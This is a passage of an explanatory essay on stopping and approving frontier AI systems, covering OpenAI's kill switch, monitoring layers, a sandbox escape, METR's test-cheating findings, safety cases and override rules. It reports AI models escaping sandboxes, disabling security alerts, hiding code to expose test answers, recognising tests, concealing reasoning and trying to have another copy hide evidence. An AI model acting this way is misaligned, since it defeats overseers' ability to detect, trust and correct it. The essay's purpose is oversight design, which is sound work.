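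An agent would gain nothing by disabling a fail-closed system, because that would cut off its own output. Agents interfering with such systems is a practical concern, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site. Failing closed doesn't help if someone runs a model on an engine without the check. The Insider reports that OpenAI continuously looks for models running outside the system.

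The disadvantage is that a fault in Control Room can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research when nothing else is wrong. That risk is probably acceptable for research. It would be harder to accept for a service with millions of users, but Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI provides to customers. Raj reports that those run on more centralised systems, which already have their own tools for taking a model down.

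Nvidia, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike are among the companies that have also developed kill switches or other controls, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company that relies on this argument needs to notice quickly when a safeguard fails and have a fast way to stop the model.

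### The stop that did not happen in September

On 20 September 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside service from an environment that should have had no internet access. Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time | Event | Minutes since first contact |
|---|---|---|
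| 9:50 | The outside service first responds to the model | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A member of staff confirms that they are reviewing the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should have.

The time a stop takes has three parts:

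total delay = detection + decision + execution

Detection took 12 minutes. Decision and execution together took another 152, but the published times don't show how that time was split. Execution was slow if staff wanted to stop the run at 10:05 but had no quick way to do it, and decision was slow if they were waiting for an automatic stop or disagreed about whether one was needed. The confusion suggests that decision took a good part of the time.

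Control Room reduces the time it takes to carry out a stop. If someone had ordered a stop through it at 10:05, the model's output would have ended by 10:06. But it would not have helped the team decide any faster. Depending on the details and severity of the case, a monitoring system can also order the stop itself, which removes most of the decision time. OpenAI was relying on an automatic stop in September too, so the new connection between monitor and stop needs to be more reliable than the old one.

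Even a stop that worked perfectly at 10:02 would have come 12 minutes after the model first contacted the outside service. If a model can do serious harm within seconds, the developer has to prevent the contact altogether. OpenAI now believes that frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access.

### Making silence lead to a halt

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted in August 2026, addresses slow decisions. It requires the safety, security and research teams either to show "conclusively" that an alert is false or to pause the activity.

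Normally, a training run continues until somebody decides to stop it, even if nobody answers an alert or the people who answer can't agree. Under the 30-minute rule, the run should halt in either case. The word "conclusively" makes the rule much stricter, because a team that thinks an alert is probably false still has to pause.

OpenAI separately aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting the activity. If everyone uses all the time available, a stop through Control Room comes just over an hour after detection. That total excludes any time before the system detects the activity.

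The September incident shows how much the rule depends on people. The alert went out at 10:02 and was genuine, so under the August wording staff should have paused the run by 10:32. The run continued for another two hours and two minutes.

A company could remove this dependence with a timer. At Fernhill, each alert might start a 30-minute countdown, after which the servers send a stop order unless two people have recorded evidence that the alert is false. The run would stop even if everyone was asleep. The timer would be fairly easy to build with a system like Control Room, since it can send the same order as a person.

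A timer also tempts engineers to clear alerts carelessly. With four minutes left and an expensive run at stake, a tired engineer may accept the first innocent explanation. Fernhill could have someone outside the research team review a sample of cleared alerts each month and publish the share that turned out to be real problems.

### What monitoring costs and catches

Stopping an AI system automatically depends on first detecting the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitoring in several layers. Small detectors called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene.

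This order keeps costs down, because the cheap probes check everything and the expensive investigators see only a small part of it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this produces false alarms. OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, because it does not yet know whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If reviewers find misbehaviour in that sample, OpenAI can estimate how much the probes are missing.

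OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, so a job that uses 1,000 chips for inference would need about 200 more, though the overhead varies a lot between jobs. The effect on the company's total costs depends on how much of its inference it monitors. Monitoring half would raise the total by about 10%. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has not disclosed this share and does not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

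To see what this spending achieves, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later. If staff had responded to the alert as quickly as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents about three hours after the escape, more than 27 hours before the breach. In an incident this slow, having a monitor matters far more than whether the stop takes 35 seconds or two hours.

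However, the replay is fairly weak evidence about future incidents. OpenAI ran it without published outside validation, and its engineers had expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents did in July. A break-in is much easier to detect once you have studied it. The September incident is better evidence because the monitors caught a live breach within 15 minutes, and nobody had rehearsed it.

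Monitors may also miss misbehaviour, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. One reason is that they read a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki says does not always accurately reflect its motives. A model that leaves its plan to cheat out of that reasoning is harder to catch than one that writes it down.

An agent can also interfere with the alarm. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts, though it may not have been trying to hide anything. An AI company can prevent this by giving agents no access to the alert system.

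### False alarms

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the detector is good, which is the main reason to have several layers. Suppose Fernhill monitors 100,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them involve a real breach. Its detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If a second layer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps the real ones, staff see about 19 alarms a day, nearly half of them real.

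Fernhill can decide how many false alarms to tolerate with the formula it used for its release threshold, which says to halt when the chance of harm exceeds D / (D + H). Suppose pausing a training run for two hours costs $50,000 in idle chips and staff time, and a break-in would cost $10 million. The limit is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 10) ≈ 0.5%

Fernhill should pause the run even if only 1 alert in 200 is real. In practice, the limit may be its staff's attention. They can investigate 19 alerts a day properly, but given 1,000, each with a 30-minute deadline, they would soon start dismissing them unread.

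Sometimes the user can check an alarm. For a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole task and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This takes little effort and makes sense when the danger is an agent doing something its user doesn't want. It doesn't protect against a malicious user, who would let the model continue.

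### Stopping a model that people rely on

Halting a training run delays the developer and costs it money, while halting a public service can hurt its users. A clinic that uses the model to check prescriptions, for example, may no longer have enough staff time to do all the checks by hand. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system could leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. A nuclear reactor also needs cooling after its control rods shut it down, but its operators know exactly what to do, whereas users who lose an AI service without warning may not know how to respond.

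This harm raises D in the formula. If a sudden withdrawal would cost customers $2 million, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 17%, and Fernhill would keep running a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million disaster. Fernhill therefore has good reason to reduce the cost of stopping before it needs to stop. It could keep an older model ready, tell customers in advance what will happen in an emergency, and let agents finish a step that would be dangerous to interrupt, unless that step caused the alarm.

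A staged rollout makes stopping cheaper, because fewer people depend on the new model at first. It also reduces the harm done while staff are deciding. Suppose Fernhill handles a million sessions a day and its new model causes 2 incidents in every 10,000. These are the results at two stages:

| Share of sessions using the new model | Incidents a day | Average time for Wald's test to decide | Extra incidents if the stop then takes 2.5 hours |
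|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | About 7 days | About 0.2 |
| 100% | 200 | Under 2 hours | About 21 |

A staged rollout slows the rate of incidents, so a delay in reporting or responding does little damage. With a full release, each hour of delay adds about eight incidents. Staging doesn't reduce the number of incidents that happen before the test reaches a decision, which is about 14 either way.

Fernhill can also automate its response with a rollback, in which the servers send all requests back to the old model as soon as the incident score reaches its halting limit. Customers keep a working service, so a false alarm is far less disruptive than it would be with a complete shutdown. However, Fernhill has to pay to keep the old model running, and a rollback helps only if the old model doesn't have the same fault. If attackers have found a phrasing that gets past the filters of both models, Fernhill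 needs to fix the filters or withdraw both models.

Smaller measures are often enough. A developer can block one account, remove the model's access to a particular tool, or restrict a risky feature to customers it has checked. Blocking an account works well against a careless user but less well against a determined attacker, who may open another. The developer can take any of these steps within minutes because every request passes through its servers.

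### Why published weights cannot be recalled

The developer loses this control when it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own inference engine, which doesn't need the developer's approval to produce output. The developer can remove the official download and stop supporting the model, but copies people already have will still work.

Building a permission check into the published software would not solve the problem, because the user controls the computer and can remove the check, just as they can remove a filter. They can also train the model further to undo its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who steals a model's weights can do the same, so even a developer that never publishes its models needs strong security before it can rely on being able to stop those models.

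A developer that plans to release a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers. Fernhill might do this for six months, rolling the model out in stages and keeping the option to withdraw it, and release the weights only if little went wrong. This would reveal many ordinary faults but less about what people could do with a modified copy, so Fernhill should also test versions with the safeguards removed.

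Some users want published weights because nobody can switch them off. A clinic that runs its own copy won't lose its prescription checks because of a false alarm at the developer or a commercial dispute. This benefit can't be separated from the risk that a dangerous copy stays in use, since a developer that could recall that copy could also recall the clinic's. A gate on publishing weights therefore needs a stricter limit than a gate on a service. The threshold formula was based on the assumption that a developer could delay a release until it was safer, but it left out the value of being able to reverse the release later.

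### Testing the whole chain

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and CIOL reports that the company has disclosed no independent results showing how Control Room performs under different conditions. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed a false alert.

OpenAI tests its safeguards internally. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or escape from their sandboxes, and auditor agents provoke misbehaviour to see whether the safeguards would detect and contain it. These tests are useful, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing the results. The failed stop in September was the kind of hidden fault that proof tests at a chemical plant are meant to find.

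An AI company can run a similar drill cheaply. It starts a harmless job that imitates a breach, waits for the monitor to flag it, and measures the time until the job's last output. By the rule of three, 300 successful drills in a row would show with 95% confidence that the chain fails less than about 1% of the time, as long as the drills are independent and resemble real breaches. Most of the drills could be automated.

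The part that depends on staff is harder to test, because people who expect a drill respond faster. An outside tester could schedule drills without telling staff, including on nights and weekends. The tester should also disable the automatic stop in some drills to find out whether staff notice that it hasn't worked.

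## Approvals that proxy signals cannot satisfy

OpenAI's Control Room runs a job only if the job's identifier links to an approved safety case. The system can confirm that the approval exists, but not that the person who gave it read the safety case. Most gates have a similar weakness. Nobody can directly observe that a model is safe, so approvers look at proxy signals that are easier to observe, such as a completed form, a passed test suite, a director's signature or a dashboard with no alerts. These signals usually accompany safety, which is why people started using them, but they can also appear when a model is unsafe.

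Approvals usually come to depend on a proxy gradually. Suppose Fernhill's first reviewer spends two days reading the laboratory's data, then ticks a box marked "evidence reviewed". The release software can only verify that the box is ticked. A year later, the company releases a model every month, nothing has gone wrong, and two hours of reading seems enough. Her successor inherits the box and the deadline but never learns that the reading used to take two days. Nobody decided to drop the review, and the records look the same as before.

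### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy never matches the goal exactly, so anyone who picks the best score partly selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Fernhill's engineers might train 20 versions of a model and submit the one that gives the fewest harmful answers in a test. If true safety and test error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a version that scores 10 points better than average will really be only about 5 points better. Retesting a model until it passes exploits the same luck. Regressional Goodhart seems the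 easiest form to beat, because an approver who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between proxy and goal changes at unusual values. Among Fernhill's ordinary training runs, fewer alerts mean better behaviour. A run with no alerts could be the best so far, but a disconnected monitor or a model that had learned to hide its behaviour would also produce none. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as a system becomes more powerful.

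In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful teams may write long risk assessments and also build safer models. If Fernhill requires 40 pages from everyone, careless teams will write 40 pages too, but their models may be no safer. Something like this may have happened with surgical checklists. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario later required checklists, and its hospitals reported using them in almost all operations. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the death rate in 101 of those hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. One explanation is that teams in the first study stopped to talk before operating, whereas the province could check only that staff had completed the list.

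*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the adversarial form as somebody trying to game the chosen proxy. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars until 2015. Its software detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The cars passed, then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

An AI developer could game a gate by training a model on the test questions. The model could also game it on its own by recognising a test and behaving better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether their models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds for this, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

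### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine has a well-measured example of a proxy that failed. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very effectively. American regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

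The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to test this at 27 centres from 1986. Patients first took the drugs for a trial period, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the main study. Everyone in the main study had therefore already passed the proxy test. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to a drug that had worked for them or to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, because too many people were dying on the drugs. These are the final figures, after an average of ten months:

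| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The risk ratio is 8.3 / 3.5, or about 2.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.7. For every 21 patients who took a drug, about one died who would otherwise have lived through those ten months.

A third drug, moricizine, looked less dangerous, so the researchers continued to study it. They stopped in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or gone into cardiac arrest within two weeks of starting treatment, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

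The extra beats were probably a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs seem to have caused other, more dangerous rhythms. More data on the extra beats would not have revealed this, because the drugs did suppress them, so the researchers had to count deaths. They expected harm so little that their original statistical plan tested only for a benefit.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by judging a filter on how many more harmful requests it makes a model refuse, rather than on whether fewer people succeed in doing harm. Fernhill's gate is better in this respect because the laboratory counts the novices who succeed. That count is still a proxy, since the novices perform a harmless task and a real attacker might be more skilled or persistent.

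### One model, three time horizons

A proxy can also depend on a scoring decision that few people notice. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT‑5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

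METR obtained three very different results, depending on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A gate that stopped any model above 50 hours would allow release under the first figure and block it under the other two. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do legitimately, but it is too lenient for a gate on dangerous abilities, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score and passes more easily. Counting cheating as success is too strict, because a model that finds the answer hasn't shown that it could do the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data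 on several of the longest tasks.

The best rule for a gate is probably to treat those tasks as untested and keep the gate closed until the testers have repaired the flaws and rerun the tasks. If the model kept finding new flaws, this could delay its release for weeks, but cheating would never help it pass.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose own model was being tested. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

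METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect something worse. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the earlier model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A gate that required fewer detected incidents than the previous model had could therefore pass a more dangerous model.

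OpenAI has proposed a different measure for capability thresholds that developers would share. InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

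### How people approve things

Adding a human approver doesn't necessarily help, because people also rely on whatever signal is easiest to read. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output over other available evidence "automation bias". In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students watched instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no alert for an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no computer.

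Professionals also defer to automated recommendations that are wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A company could reduce this effect by having approvers record their own view before they see any automated recommendation.

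The number of requests matters too. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit. Researchers call this alert fatigue. Many warnings are trivial, so ignoring one isn't always a mistake, but someone who has dismissed 50 trivial warnings may not read the next one carefully.

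In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of its requests for permission to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. The company also found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less.

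The 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users check the requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so careful users would have approved most of them, and someone who approved everything without reading it would give the same answer 93% of the time. To find out whether users check, Anthropic would need to know how often they refuse the bad requests.

### An approval, field by field

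Fernhill's certificate in the earlier example contained two signatures. A stronger version would be a record that the company's servers check before any release:

| Field | Contents | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hashes of the weights, filters, instructions and list of tools | Approving one version and releasing another |
| Scope | The users, tools and network access that the approval covers | Using an approval for internal tests to justify a public release |
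| Evidence | The test results, with the names of the outsiders who produced them | Letting applicants assess their own work |
| Reason | A written explanation of why the evidence meets the limit, with an answer to the strongest objection | Signing without reading |
| Approver | A named person who gains nothing from the launch | Spreading the decision so widely that nobody made it |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the approval early | Relying on old results |
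| Default | Refusal if any field is missing, out of date or inconsistent | Treating silence as consent |

The first field uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Before releasing a model, the server calculates its hash and compares it with the hash in the approval. A model's name would be much weaker evidence, because a company can change a model and keep the name.

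The hash has to cover the filters and the model's instructions as well as the weights. Fernhill passed its second test by improving the filters, so the same weights without those filters should not pass. But correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would then also end the approval. Fernhill could list in advance a few kinds of change that need only a short retest, as long as the list doesn't become an easy way to avoid the full test.

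The scope field matters because a model that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. OpenAI handles this by reviewing at each stage whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A good result at one stage is weak evidence of safety at the next. The sandbox may prevent most of the harm during research, but it protects much less once the model can use an employee's computer.

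OpenAI refused to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is some evidence that its reviews are more than a formality. According to press reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. However, OpenAI writes only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, so an outsider can't tell whose approval any particular model needed.

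Outside testers who supply evidence for the evidence field still depend on the applicant for access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people there for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

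Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under such terms, an approval should list what the assessors requested and did not receive. Otherwise, a lack of bad findings could mean that the assessors couldn't look in the right place.

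Refusal by default is easier to write into software than to maintain in a meeting. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe. If a server releases a model only when the record is complete, somebody at least has to make the case for release.

### What a signature can prove

Software companies already use much of the technology that such a record needs. An attestation is a signed statement of facts about a piece of software, such as who built it and from which source code. With in-toto, an open-source attestation system, a project's owner lists the steps the software must go through and who may carry out each one. Whoever completes a step signs a record containing the hashes of the files that went in and came out. Before installing the software, a customer's computer can check that the right people signed. It can also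 use the hashes to check that the files leaving each step match those entering the next, which would reveal a file swapped between testing and packaging.

Another standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades how much customers can trust the record of how software was built. The first level requires that a record exist. The second requires a separate build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose software it is building, so they can't forge a record.

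Fernhill's laboratory could use the same method. It would sign a statement giving the model's hash, the date the laboratory tested it, and the measured ratio of 1.25. Fernhill's servers could then refuse any model without a matching statement.

The signature would prove that someone with the laboratory's key signed exactly those words, but not that the test was good, that the number was right or that the signer had read the report. In 2019, attackers broke into the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build its network management software. Early the next year they added their own code to an update, which the company itself then signed and sent out, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Stricter protection of the build system could have made that attack harder, but a signature does not make the review behind it more careful.

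### Planted faults as a test of reviewers

A company can test its reviewers by giving them cases that contain deliberate faults. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. If the screener spots the weapon, the software reveals that it was fake, and if the screener misses it, the software records the miss.

In tests with dummy weapons, American screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and government auditors later reported that detection got worse as the tests became more realistic. In 2015, according to ABC News, undercover investigators got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those investigators knew the procedures and were trying to defeat them, so the figure is closer to a determined attacker's chance of success than to an ordinary passenger's. That makes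 it more relevant to a gate that has to stop such an attacker.

Reviewers are also less likely to notice a fault when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Planting faults may therefore improve reviews as well as measure them, because reviewers see faults more often.

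With a measured detection rate, a company can calculate what an approval is worth. Suppose 5% of the models that reach Fernhill's reviewers are unsafe. The reviewers catch 80% of these and wrongly refuse 5% of the safe ones. The share of approved models that are unsafe is then

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

If the reviewers caught only 30%, the share would be 3.7%. If they approved everything, it would be 5%, the same as with no review. The approval records would look identical in all three cases.

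Fernhill might test its reviewers by planting a hash from the wrong version, leaving a failed test out of a summary, or submitting a model that its engineers had trained to misbehave. By the rule of three, a reviewer who caught all 60 of 60 such faults would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted faults, so someone outside the review team should design them and keep changing them. The servers also have to block the planted submissions in case a reviewer approves one.

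This method measures only how well reviewers catch the faults that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who is excellent at finding missing tests could still overlook a new kind of deception by the model.

### Safety cases

Fernhill's reason field could contain a single paragraph or, at its fullest, a safety case like those British nuclear operators have to submit. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an argument for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also considers using safety cases to decide whether to develop a system, including whether to train it.

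A safety case makes missing evidence easier to see than a form does. Fernhill might claim that its model won't make novices more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at making a weapon. That claim holds only if the laboratory task resembles the real one, the filters work against people trying to evade them, and nobody can steal the unfiltered model. A laboratory result of 1.25 would pass on a form, but a reader of the safety case could see that this result doesn't show whether the model could be stolen, and ask what other evidence Fernhill has.

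OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. It calls full safety cases a "north star" to work towards, because AI systems gain new and complex behaviour as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not internal use or public release.

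The journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the steps for approving a run:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
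4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The written dissent is probably the most useful of these steps, because it makes finding fault somebody's job. The individual vetoes also help, since two enthusiastic executives can't outvote a worried one. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager at the same company, under much the same commercial pressure. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. OpenAI tries to counter the commercial pressure by including safety in performance reviews and making the leader of each run responsible for its safety case.

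One rule in the guidelines would still accept a proxy, because it pauses a run automatically only if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. In the September incident, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes and the run continued, so this rule would not have stopped it. Acknowledging an alert is not enough to satisfy OpenAI's separate 30-minute rule.

The guidelines also protect the evidence that goes into later safety cases. They call for write-once storage of agents' records, so nobody can alter them after an incident. They also call for hiding the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, from the automated graders that score its work in training.

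The reasoning is hidden from graders because penalising it during RL can teach the model to disguise it. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat, then cheats, and a grader sees the reasoning and lowers the score. Training can reduce the penalty by teaching the model either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn. In an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, penalising such reasoning led a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. If the graders see only the work, training puts less pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, which then remains more useful to the monitors.

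OpenAI may catch less cheating at first because its grader doesn't read the reasoning. Some pressure on the reasoning also remains, because a company that discards every training run with suspicious reasoning will gradually select models whose reasoning looks innocent. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from grading every attempt, since a company makes far fewer decisions about whole runs. But it grows each time the company retrains a model just to stop monitors from flagging it.

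### When the safety case becomes a proxy

A safety case can fail badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified unresolved. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without checking it properly. The Ministry had the document and the independent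 endorsement, but not the analysis that both were supposed to represent.

An AI company could easily repeat this. A long safety case is impressive, and a language model can write one in minutes. An approver who doesn't have time to read 300 pages may only check that every section is there, as if the safety case were a form. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement, but he doesn't think completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list covers only the risks its writers thought of, and a very capable model might do something they didn't anticipate.

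Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming from the start that the equipment is safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. A good review process might have caught the Nimrod's problems. A reader looking for unresolved hazards would have found many, and errors planted in the safety case could have shown that the independent adviser wasn't checking it.

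This defence is reasonable, but it depends on someone wanting to find the faults. If the company rewards approvers for keeping to the schedule, it will eventually get safety cases that are short and readable but wrong.

### How far an approval can avoid proxies

Before a release, nobody can observe what harm the model will do, so all the evidence is to some degree a proxy for safety, even a careful trial with hundreds of novices. A developer can still make the proxies much harder to satisfy with an unsafe model. An applicant can easily provide a signature for an unsafe model, but if an outside laboratory tests that exact model, identified by its hash, on new tasks, a good result is difficult to get without improving the safeguards.

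Software can reliably refuse an approval that has the wrong version, an expired date, a missing report or a signature from someone who isn't on the list. Developers can use planted faults to measure how good the evidence is and how well the reviewer has understood it. But a model may still know when people are testing it and hide what it would otherwise do. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with traditional tests before deployment, because testers need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Until testers have that access and better methods, the safest approvals for very capable models are narrow and temporary, and the developer can still withdraw them.

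## Overrides, and what ends a halt

Fernhill's rule allowed an override if the full board voted for it and published its reasons. Most safety rules have such an exception, because the people who write a limit can't foresee every case. A laboratory might mix up its two groups of novices and report a meaningless ratio. Stopping can also do more harm than continuing, for example if a clinic relies on the model to check prescriptions. If a rule has no exception, people who are sure it is wrong will probably find a way round it, and they won't keep a record.

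### What makes an override safe

Section 50.54(x) of the American nuclear regulations, for example, lets a reactor's staff depart from their licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no action the licence allows would obviously provide it. A senior operator individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve the departure first, and the company must report it to the NRC within an hour. The exception covers only actions that protect the public, so lost electricity sales never justify a departure.

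The rule settles who may override, on what evidence, for how long, and who hears about it. Fernhill could answer the same questions well or badly:

| Question | Safer answer | Answer that leaves a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | People who lose nothing if the release slips | The manager whose deadline is at stake |
| On what evidence? | New facts showing that the test was faulty or that stopping does more harm | Nothing went wrong last time |
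| For how long? | One release, with a higher level of approval for any renewal | Until somebody objects |
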